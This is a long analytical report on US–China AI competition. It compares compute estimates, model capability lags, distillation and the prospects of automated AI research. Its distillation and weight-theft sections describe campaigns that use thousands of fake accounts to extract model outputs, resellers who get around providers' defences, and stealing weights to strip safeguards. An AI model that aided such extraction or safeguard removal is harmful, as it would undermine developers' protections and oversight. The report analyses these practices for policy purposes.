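The Institute for Progress published a higher estimate in October. According to ServerNews, a Russian technology site, the institute put China's computing power at 4.6 million H100e and expected it to reach 8.8 million in 2027. The study covers the same four channels as ChinaTalk's chip count, and its figure for rented chips is nearly the same, at 1 million. It attributes 22% of the total to smuggling, or about 1 million H100e, which is more than twice ChinaTalk's figure. That leaves about 2.6 million for chips that China bought legally or made itself, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.4 million.

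Part of the difference is real growth between April and October. Huawei's chips alone should add 0.88 million H100e over the whole of 2026. The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours also says Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year for AI. These cards are normally used for gaming and design, and fall just under the export limits.

In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model to estimate that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's supply, or roughly 1.2 million H100e. That implies a total supply of about 6 million H100e.

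The institute's forecast of China's computing power in 2027 may already be too high. More than two-fifths of the expected increase came from growth in rented computing power, which was forecast to reach 2.8 million H100e, but the United States restricted rentals a few weeks after the forecast. The institute also expected American designs to provide about 65% of China's computing power that year.

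### Why the figures differ

Some estimates leave out rented chips. Epoch AI's smuggling study, for example, implies a total of about 2 million at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's April count comes to 1.8 million without rentals. The two totals are close partly because ChinaTalk took its figures for Nvidia's legal sales and Huawei's production from Epoch AI.

Others count one year's production. In work published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Feith cites an earlier Institute for Progress estimate that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300s in 2026 and Huawei would produce 62,000 to 160,000. The US figure must refer to chips that American companies design, since Taiwan makes nearly all of them. It is 43 to 111 times Huawei's. The gap in the chips each country already has is much smaller because China's stock includes years of Nvidia purchases.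 The production gap is more relevant to what would happen if China lost access to American chips altogether.

The Chinese government reports computing power in exaflops. One exaflop is a billion billion operations a second, but the figure means little without knowing how long the numbers are. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports an official total of 1,882 exaflops and calculates that it would shrink to 120–230 by the standard of the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that uses 64-bit arithmetic. If the official figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals

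1,882 exaflops ÷ 989 trillion operations per second ≈ 1.9 million H100s.

If the figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is twice as fast as at 16 bits, it equals only about 950,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). In a report, the research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur forecast 2,577 exaflops in 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. At 16 bits, that would be about 2.6 million H100e.

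H100e totals also ignore memory, so the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China legally bought count as only 224,000 H100e. However, ChinaTalk thinks an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running a finished model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an index from November 2026 that compares chips for running finished models by their speed, their memory and the links between them.

| Source | Date | What it covers | Method | China's computing power |
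|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | Chips in China, all uses | Legal sales, Chinese production and smuggling | About 2 million H100e |
| ChinaTalk, first article | April 2026 | Owned and rented chips, all uses | Chips supplied | 2.8 million H100e |
| ChinaTalk, second article | April 2026 | Chips needed for all uses | Workloads | 2.8 million H100e |
| Institute for Progress, in ServerNews | October 2026 | Owned and rented chips, all uses | Chips supplied | 4.6 million H100e |
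| ChinaTalk, new model | November 2026 | Owned and rented chips, all uses | Calculated from the share of rented chips | About 6 million H100e |
| IDC and Inspur, in Global Times | Forecast for 2026 | "Intelligent computing power" | Industry report | 2,577 exaflops |
| Institute for Progress, in Feith | Forecast for 2026 | Huawei's production in one year | Chips produced | 0.2–0.5 million H100e |

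Even estimates with the same scope can differ in how they count chips that nobody is using yet. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, many H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong and could ease China's shortage if Beijing let them in.

### The American share and the 16-fold advantage

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Other estimates are similar. According to Just Security, the US Federal Reserve put the American share of high-end AI computing power at about 74% in October 2025. tportal's *Kina pokušava sustići SAD u presudnoj utrci, no ključ drži*, drawing on The Economist, reports that China had about a seventh as much computing power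 as the United States at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's shares count chips by location rather than by user, so a chip that ByteDance rents in Johor counts as Malaysian. World sales through 2025 and Nvidia's production since then suggest a world total of roughly 40 million H100e in October 2026. Counting another million H100e rented abroad as China's would raise its share of that total to between 12% and 13% and cut the American lead from about seven to one to about six to one.

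The Institute for Progress estimates a much larger American advantage in training compute, about 16 times. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) also uses this figure for training compute. 80,000 Hours applies it to AI computing power in general, which is probably too high if the institute's total for China, 4.6 million H100e, is right. The US would then have about 74 million H100e, but all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 and everything Nvidia is expected to make in 2026 come to about 43 million. Chips made in 2026 by Google, Amazon and AMD would probably not make up the difference, and part of the world's supply is in neither country.

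The two ratios can both be right, because many of China's chips are poorly suited to training. H20s and Huawei's cheaper chips are better at running finished models than at training new ones, and many of the other chips are in small data centres.

### Horinger and the value of a large cluster

When developers train a model on thousands of chips, each chip works on different text. After every step, the chips combine their adjustments to the model's weights before they continue. Fast cables carry those adjustments within a data centre, but the links between distant sites are much slower, so chips at separate sites spend more time waiting. A country with a million chips in one place can therefore train a very large model faster than a country with the same number spread across a hundred sites.

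Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100e of computing power. That is 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Colossus 2 must therefore have nearly 1.2 million H100e, about a quarter of Epoch AI's total for all of China. If both sites used the same share of their peak speed, a training run that took Colossus 2 one month would take Horinger about 14 months.

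Epoch AI follows the construction of Horinger in satellite images. It treats a building as open once the structure is complete and there are signs of activity, such as spinning cooling-tower fans or parked cars. The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much power the chips inside can use. Horinger had 19,000 H100e in June 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to have 141,000 in early 2028. Even then, it would have about an eighth of the computing power Colossus 2 has now.

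Chinese developers can use larger clusters abroad. Distance from China doesn't make these clusters less useful for large training runs, because the delay that matters is between one chip and another, not between the chips and engineers in Beijing. ChinaTalk doubted in April that rented chips would be useful for such runs, citing the delay in sending data over long distances, but by November it counted the rented clusters among China's most useful. On its figures, China has about 3.6 million H100e in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, a third of it rented, though a cluster near that minimum size is tiny compared with Colossus 2.

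A country's total computing power matters more for work that doesn't require one huge cluster, such as answering users' questions and running small experiments. With enough engineering, a company can also split a training run between several sites.

China has plenty of electricity and buildings for more chips. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis figures of 24 gigawatts of working data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, with about 50 more under construction or announced in China. At Horinger's ratio of computing power to electricity, 24 gigawatts would support about 11 million H100e, roughly twice the highest estimate of what China has, so much of that capacity must either be used for ordinary computing or still lack chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that energy won't be a big obstacle for the United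 States in 2027 and 2028, because the supply of chips determines how much electricity is needed. According to the paper, China would be in a much stronger position if the decisive advances came in the 2030s.

### Who controls the American chips

Most American computing power belongs to companies that compete with one another. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 63% in early 2024. That is an average of 14% each, more than China's 10%. The five companies use their chips for search, advertising and cloud customers as well as for training new models, and some of the chips are outside the United States. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five would invest about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance.

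The leading American developers each have much less computing power than the national total suggests. ChinaTalk estimates that Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, around 6% of the world total. China as a whole had more than that. If Beijing put most of the country's chips into one project, that project could in principle have more computing power than a single American company.

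Combining China's chips would be difficult because they come from many manufacturers, need different software, and are spread over many sites that belong to competing companies. The American government could also cut off access to the rented chips. And if it responded by combining American companies' chips, China would again be far behind.

### The Gulf states, Europe and everyone else

Epoch AI's figures leave about 18% of the world's AI computing power for all other countries, including the Malaysian data centres that serve Chinese customers. Even if one country had the entire 18%, it would have only a quarter as much computing power as the United States. The Gulf states have money and energy but depend on imported chips, and Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt their investment in AI. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*,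 scaling01 writes that Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown no serious interest in doing so.

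## How far a lead in compute becomes a lead in AI models

The best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by roughly half a year, although the United States has 16 times as much training compute as China, according to the Institute for Progress. Computing power and algorithms improve so fast that even a 16-fold advantage gives a lead of only about a year, and Chinese developers have several ways to make up part of that lead.

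### The arithmetic of a lag

A developer can improve its models by using more chips or by getting more out of each chip. "Effective compute" combines the two. If a new training method needs half as much computing power for the same result, a developer that adopts it doubles its effective compute without using more chips.

Suppose one developer always has a sixteenth of another's computing power but knows the same methods. It will match the leader's present model once its own effective compute has grown 16-fold. In general,

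lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute).

If computing power grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. The lag is then

ln 16 ÷ ln 13.5 ≈ 2.77 ÷ 2.60 ≈ 1.07 years,

or about 13 months.

The lead in time grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio. Each doubling of the ratio adds only a little over three months, so a lead of 26 months would require 256 times as much computing power. If effective compute across the field grew more slowly, at fourfold a year, a 16-fold advantage would be worth two years instead of about 13 months.

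The inputs to this calculation are illustrative. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the Institute for Progress also gets 13 months by applying the historical relation between compute and capabilities to its 16-fold ratio. Both calculations start from the same ratio, so their agreement isn't surprising.

If one counts all AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad, the American advantage is only about sixfold, which gives a lag of eight months. Chinese developers would then need little special help to be as close as they are. AI Futures Project puts US compute at five times China's and expects a US lead of three to six months, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. A single company usually develops a model, so the most relevant ratio may be between the compute of the leading developer on each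 side, which outsiders know least about.

The rate of algorithmic progress is also in dispute. The compute needed to match an existing model, which is what matters for a follower, may fall much faster than threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the training compute of models that reached the same test scores at different times. Its estimates of the yearly fall range from 16-fold to 60-fold, depending on the averaging method, and its author expects about 20-fold over the following year. At that rate, a 16-fold ratio would be worth only about 11 months. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought the estimates too high but agreed that threefold was too low for catching up. However, some of the later models that needed less compute probably learned from stronger ones, so the faster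 rate may already include the effect of this distillation and can't show that Chinese developers would do as well without it.

### Capability indices

To measure a lag, one needs a single scale for models that are good at different things. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes, borrows a method from school examinations. As scaling01 explains, it gives each model an ability and each benchmark, or standard test, a difficulty and a slope. The slope reflects how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model's expected score is

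1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.2, a model five points above that should score about 73%, and one five points below about 27%. Epoch AI fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes to the known scores at once, so it can compare models that were scored on different tests.

By this measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours put the gap at six and a half months. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and comparisons of open-weight models with closed ones tend to produce a smaller gap. Epoch AI put that gap at four months on average since January 2026. Mozilla, a non-profit that campaigns for open models, estimated 4.4 months from the length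 of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

The choice of tests can change the estimated lag by months. When the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 pointed out that none of the 35 tested hacking or biology, and that few involved serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. On Artificial Analysis's index, which gives more than half its weight to coding and tasks for AI agents, Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind. Its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index implied a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

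All of these figures count the months since American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. China may take longer than that to reach the current American level if an American company has just made a large advance. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in about March 2027, 11 months after its release in April.

Release dates probably understate the American lead. ChinaTalk adds two months to its estimate because American companies often hold back their best models for some time, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, said the gap "may in fact be widening" for this reason, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

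### Government tests

Governments test models themselves partly because developers choose flattering benchmarks. DeepSeek presented its V4 Pro as roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek's model nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but did worse in abstract reasoning, hacking and software development. CAISI also concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder notes that Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap, and that a US agency may have a political interest in finding a wider one.

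The UK's AI Security Institute gave a more favourable assessment than CAISI. According to NDTV, it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 comparable to closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* describes the tests as hacking exercises. Some were single tasks, such as finding a security flaw or analysing encryption, and others were long attacks that the model had to carry out alone. The British result therefore covers one dangerous skill, whereas CAISI's covers five fields.

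The two governments then tested Kimi K3 together. Moonshot had claimed that the model was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Heffernan reports that in the joint test it was much worse than those models at hacking. Moonshot's claim is better supported for coding, where scaling01 judged Kimi K3 comparable to the leading American models.

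| Source | Chinese models | What the comparison covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models since 2023 | Many benchmarks on one scale | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| 80,000 Hours | Best models, late 2026 | Dozens of tests | 6.5 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Epoch AI's index, preliminary score | 4.4–5.3 months |
| CAISI, in The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, software, mathematics, science, abstract reasoning | About 8 months |
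| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |

The most recent comparison points to a slightly larger gap than the ones from the summer. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) cited an Epoch AI report that put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic has since released a stronger model.

### Published research and open weights

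A company that follows can avoid much of the leader's trial and error. OpenAI's release of o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, showed other developers that the approach worked. Several had their own versions within months. Earlier, a small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. Both examples come from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

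Waiting also makes some inputs cheaper. American developers pay high prices for new training data and for simulated workplaces where models practise tasks. Suppliers often sell the same material to others months later for much less. ChinaTalk calls all such benefits "drafting", after the cycling technique of riding close behind another rider to save energy.

Epoch AI doubts that copied ideas could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving its own models in that time. American developers also read Chinese papers, and if both sides adopt a method that halves the cost of training, the ratio of their compute stays the same.

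When DeepSeek or Alibaba publishes a model's weights, other Chinese companies can build on the model instead of starting from nothing, which partly makes up for China's chips being scattered among many owners. Anyone else can build on it too, and the American coding company Cursor built one of its models on a Chinese one.

American restrictions may have encouraged this openness. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counted how often programmers copied language-model projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Around major US policy announcements, the weekly number rose by 0.143 copies per Chinese project and 0.012 per American one. After the 2022 export controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards compressing models and running them efficiently. These are correlations, and China was already promoting open-source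 software before the controls. The copies also indicate interest in a project, but don't show that Chinese models improved faster as a result.

### DeepSeek's efficiency

DeepSeek became the main example of building a strong model with less compute when it released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. Reports that the company had trained a rival to the best American models for $6 million helped cut Nvidia's market value by almost $600 billion in a day.

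The $6 million is about the cost of renting chips at $2 an hour for the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. It leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the company's own data centres. DeepSeek also had more hardware than the story suggested. By mid-2022 its parent, the trading firm High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the best in the world, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

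DeepSeek's engineering was still impressive. A language model stores data about the text it has processed so far in scarce high-bandwidth memory, and DeepSeek found a way to compress this data. It also simplified reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Developers had often trained a second model to judge how well the first was doing. DeepSeek's method instead has the model answer each question several times and rewards the answers that are better than the group's average. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

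CSET's *DeepSeek's Release of an Open-Weight Frontier AI Model* cites an assessment that a shortage of compute probably prompted some of DeepSeek's innovations. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean the export controls failed. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that it is harder for controls to affect a single training run than a whole industry. A country can gather enough chips to train one excellent model but too few to run it for everyone who wants it, or for a dozen other companies to try different approaches.

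DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could apply them to far more chips. An efficiency gain narrows the gap only while the other side lacks it. On the assumptions above, a secret method that halved the compute needed for training would gain its developer about three months.

### How distillation works

Distillation comes closer to helping only the follower, because the company with the best model has no better one to learn from. Toner (2026) describes it as prompting one AI model to produce outputs that developers can use to train another. In practice, a developer might proceed as follows:

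1. It collects or generates thousands of questions in a field where it wants to improve, such as fixing software bugs.
2. It sends them to a stronger model and records the answers, with as much of the reasoning as it can get.
3. It throws out the bad answers. For software, it can run the code and see whether it works.
4. It trains its own model to predict the remaining answers piece by piece, just as it would train on text from the internet.

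The savings come mainly from avoiding reinforcement learning. A model that solves a hard problem only once in 100 attempts needs about 100 attempts to produce one good example to learn from. A stronger model might supply that example on its first try. American developers now spend more than half their computing power on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

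DeepSeek has published results from distilling its own models. It trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, R1, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. A model's size limits how much it can learn this way. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

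A stronger model can also help train another model without supplying answers to copy. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes developers using a stronger model to remove errors from training data, or to grade another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading is especially useful for tasks with no simple answer, such as rewriting a large program in another language.

Most distillation is legitimate. Companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The dispute is over "adversarial" distillation, in which a developer uses false identities or other tricks to distill a model whose owner has forbidden it.

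### The accusations and China's denial

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to exchange over 16 million messages with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them and concentrated on coding. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to CNAS. In September Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba.

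OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, although Google named no companies. Fudan University cites a Bloomberg report from April that the three American rivals had begun sharing information to detect distillation. A White House memo that month accused foreign actors of copying American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. In July, US officials said that Moonshot had built a platform for copying Anthropic's Fable model undetected (Fedasiuk 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*).

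The accusations rest mostly on evidence that only the American companies can see. A developer can check who pays for an account, where its requests come from, whether thousands of accounts send nearly identical prompts, and how quickly they all move to a new model. Outsiders can examine the finished models. Some Chinese models write measurably like American ones, and some occasionally call themselves Claude or ChatGPT. The internet is full of text that ChatGPT wrote, which weakens this evidence because a model could pick up these habits there.

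The Chinese embassy called the accusations "entirely unfounded", according to Heffernan, and several leading Chinese developers dispute that distillation explains their progress. The accusers have a commercial interest. Anthropic, for example, competes with the companies that it says have stayed close to American models through distillation and loopholes in export controls. But three American companies have separately described similar campaigns in some detail, and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that the practice was widespread. Distillation very likely happened on a large scale, but it is harder to tell how much it helped.

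### How much of the gap distillation closes

Based partly on DeepSeek's published experiments with R1, the Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months that China would otherwise lose for lack of compute. 80,000 Hours compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The lag formula gives a similar figure of 6.4 months for a factor of four. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation.

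The volume of data was large enough to matter. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimates that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report contained 150–400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Developers have distilled R1 with only about 4 billion tokens. But Lambert calls the impact of the three campaigns "very mixed" in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, and notes that nobody knows how much the companies used Claude without being detected.

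Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House committee on China, accepts that the distillation campaigns are serious but argues that they don't fully explain Chinese progress. Distillation can improve a model only up to a point, and Chinese developers have published innovations that American researchers recognise as real. Researchers in China were also well represented at leading AI conferences before any of the accusations were made.

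Chan's view and the Institute for Progress's estimate are easier to reconcile than they seem. If distillation is worth six months, Chinese developers without it would be about a year behind the world's best models. Only very good engineers could manage that, because a company has to build a strong model of its own before it can learn much from a better one. Distillation can therefore explain half the missing gap but a smaller share of China's progress.

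The figure of one-half is still uncertain. Measuring the effect properly would require training the same large model twice, with and without the American data. CNAS points out that no outsider has the data and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The estimate also depends on the 13-month lag expected from compute alone. If the real lag is nine months once American companies' unreleased models are counted, as ChinaTalk believes, then distillation and everything else have shortened it by only four months. ChinaTalk nevertheless suspects that American advances are worth more than 6.5 months to China. Both can be true only if the American lead would otherwise be well over 13 months, which would require American developers to have better algorithms as well as more chips.

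New defences may provide some evidence of how much distillation narrows the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try harder to detect suspicious requests. Anthropic's early figures suggest these measures have reduced the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways round them. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning is also less effective for coding, because customers have to see the commands the model runs and the code it writes.

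If distillation is as important as the Institute for Progress thinks, the Chinese lag, which Tom's Hardware reports is estimated at nine months, should grow during 2027. But the United States restricted chip rentals at almost the same time, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed models because it can't get enough chips. It will be hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

### Stealing the weights

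A spy who copied a model's weights would get the whole model at once. Kimi K3's weights are about 1.56 terabytes of data, which an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could transfer in three and a half hours. The spy could then remove the model's safeguards, read the reasoning that its owner hides from customers, and train the model further.

The thief's lag on the stolen model would be almost zero on the day of the theft. The lag would then grow again, because the thief wouldn't have the experiments and staff behind the next version. An organisation that could steal each new model would stay level, but it would have to get past the same company's security every few months. CNAS says that American developers have invested heavily in protecting their weights, and distillation is attractive partly because it avoids those defences.

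A country that steals or distills a model still needs chips to run it, and ChinaTalk notes that deploying such models on a large scale takes a lot of computing power. Mozilla's suggested setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 AI chips to run one copy of the model. A country with the right weights but few chips could still use the model for a small number of valuable tasks, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software, but it couldn't offer the model to hundreds of millions of people or run huge numbers of copies at once.

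### More compute, better algorithms

The lag formula assumes that both sides know the same methods. It may therefore understate how far behind the side with fewer chips would be, because researchers need computing power to discover those methods.

An idea that works in a small model often fails in a large one, so developers test ideas at several sizes before they risk a full training run. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use most of their computing power for such experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu, which can learn from others' results, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as those two companies combined, so it could try far more ideas and test them in larger models.

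Some discoveries also give the biggest benefit to companies with the most chips. The share of compute saved by the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, grows with the size of the training run, so companies with larger runs gain more from it. Google and OpenAI, which both had plenty of compute, developed the modern language model, the rules for predicting how models improve with size, and reasoning models. Leading US companies can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek.

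On the other hand, a company short of chips has a strong reason to look for ways to use less compute, and it can take risks on a small training run that would be too expensive on a very large one. DeepSeek's work shows that this happens. But such a company also has fewer chips for testing new methods, and Epoch AI thinks that compute-rich companies are more likely to find them faster.

If American developers also have more efficient methods, their advantage in effective compute is larger than their advantage in chips. Suppose they have 16 times as much compute and their methods are twice as efficient. They then have 32 times as much effective compute, and their competitors lag by 16 months instead of 13. The extra three months would last only as long as the methods stayed secret. AI that does AI research could make this effect much stronger, because a company with more chips could run more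 artificial researchers.

So far, the measured gap between American and Chinese models has shown no clear trend. Epoch AI tentatively suggests this is because the compute gap hasn't changed much either. American companies are now building data centres with millions of chips each, while Chinese companies are losing access to rented chips. If compute matters as much as the formula implies, the gap between their models should widen over the next two or three years, though by months and not in proportion to the gap in chips.

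## Whether the lead decides which state arrives first

If both countries kept improving their models at today's pace, the United States would reach transformative AI about half a year before China. That lead might not last, because China is learning to make the necessary chips, spies can steal American secrets, and American companies may decide to slow down. It could also grow, because AI has begun to speed up AI research, and the companies with the most chips can run the most AI.

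### The case for the United States

AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. It then assumes, in China's favour, that Beijing gathers chips equal to 10% of the world's supply into one national project, while American companies go on competing and the largest has 15–20%. The largest American company would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as many chips as the Chinese project. By the lag formula, that ratio gives a lead of only two or three months, so the Chinese government could almost catch up without making any more chips if it could combine those of its rival companies.

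Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for that year, by which the company expects transformative AI to exist. In the first, the US government has tightened chip controls and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the second, it has left the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind, though Anthropic warns that China could even overtake the United States.

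Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, so its figure of 12 to 24 months needs support from elsewhere. In a report for the Institute for Progress, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best policies could produce a lead of more than two years. They start from a lead of eight months and a tenfold advantage in compute. Tighter controls could raise that advantage above 100-fold, which would add 10 or 11 months by the lag formula, and stopping distillation might add another seven. The total of about 26 months depends on every policy working, and the figure for distillation comes from the American AI industry.

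### Why the date matters

The AI Futures Project expects the decisive years to be 2027 and 2028, too early for Chinese chipmakers to catch up. It thinks China could make large numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s under weak export controls, or in the late 2030s under strict ones. Having the decisive years fall that late would help China, especially if its engineers had by then turned their prototype EUV machine into one fit for mass production.

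Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive have changed a lot. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's model forecast superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, for 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Eleven months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather have it alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

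Others expect it later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Fist and colleagues cite a simple model from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which AI can do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

Opinions about timing can change the answer more than opinions about chips. Suppose the United States has a 90% chance of arriving first if transformative AI comes before 2030, and a 50% chance if it comes later. Someone who thinks the earlier date is 70% likely should then give the United States a chance of

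0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

Someone who thinks it only 20% likely would get 58%. The inputs are invented, and 50% may overstate China's chances if equipment controls hold through the 2030s.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The forecasts moved earlier mainly because of a METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 after 11 weeks of work inside the company. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. Human researchers still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants.

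The estimate is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered any figure from 1.3 to 3 times to be plausible, and that before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful. The measure may also exaggerate the improvement because it relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Fist and colleagues note that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August, though METR also had data on unreleased models.

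Even a doubling of pace would matter a great deal if it happened on only one side. Suppose a Chinese developer is 6.5 months behind the American leader, and the leader doubles its pace for a year while the Chinese developer doesn't. The leader makes two years of progress at the old rate, and the Chinese developer makes one. The Chinese developer would then need 18.5 months at its old pace to reach the leader's new level. That gap is within Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months, and it would arise without any new export controls.

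However, Chinese developers are likely to keep making progress. According to Anthropic, they also use AI in their research, including American models. The gap would grow only to the extent that American companies had better AI systems doing research, or more chips to run them on.

### Whether experiments limit automated research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) divides the compute used in automated research into compute for running the AI researchers, testing their ideas and training the next model. Most of the dispute is about testing. If researchers must try every promising idea on a large model, a million extra AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips.

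Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which indicates how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. A standard formula that gives research labour and experimental compute equal weight is

progress = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

Suppose AI makes research labour 100 times more plentiful while experimental compute stays the same. Progress becomes about 30 times faster if σ is 2, but only twice as fast if σ is 0.5. As σ approaches zero, the benefit of the extra labour shrinks to nothing.

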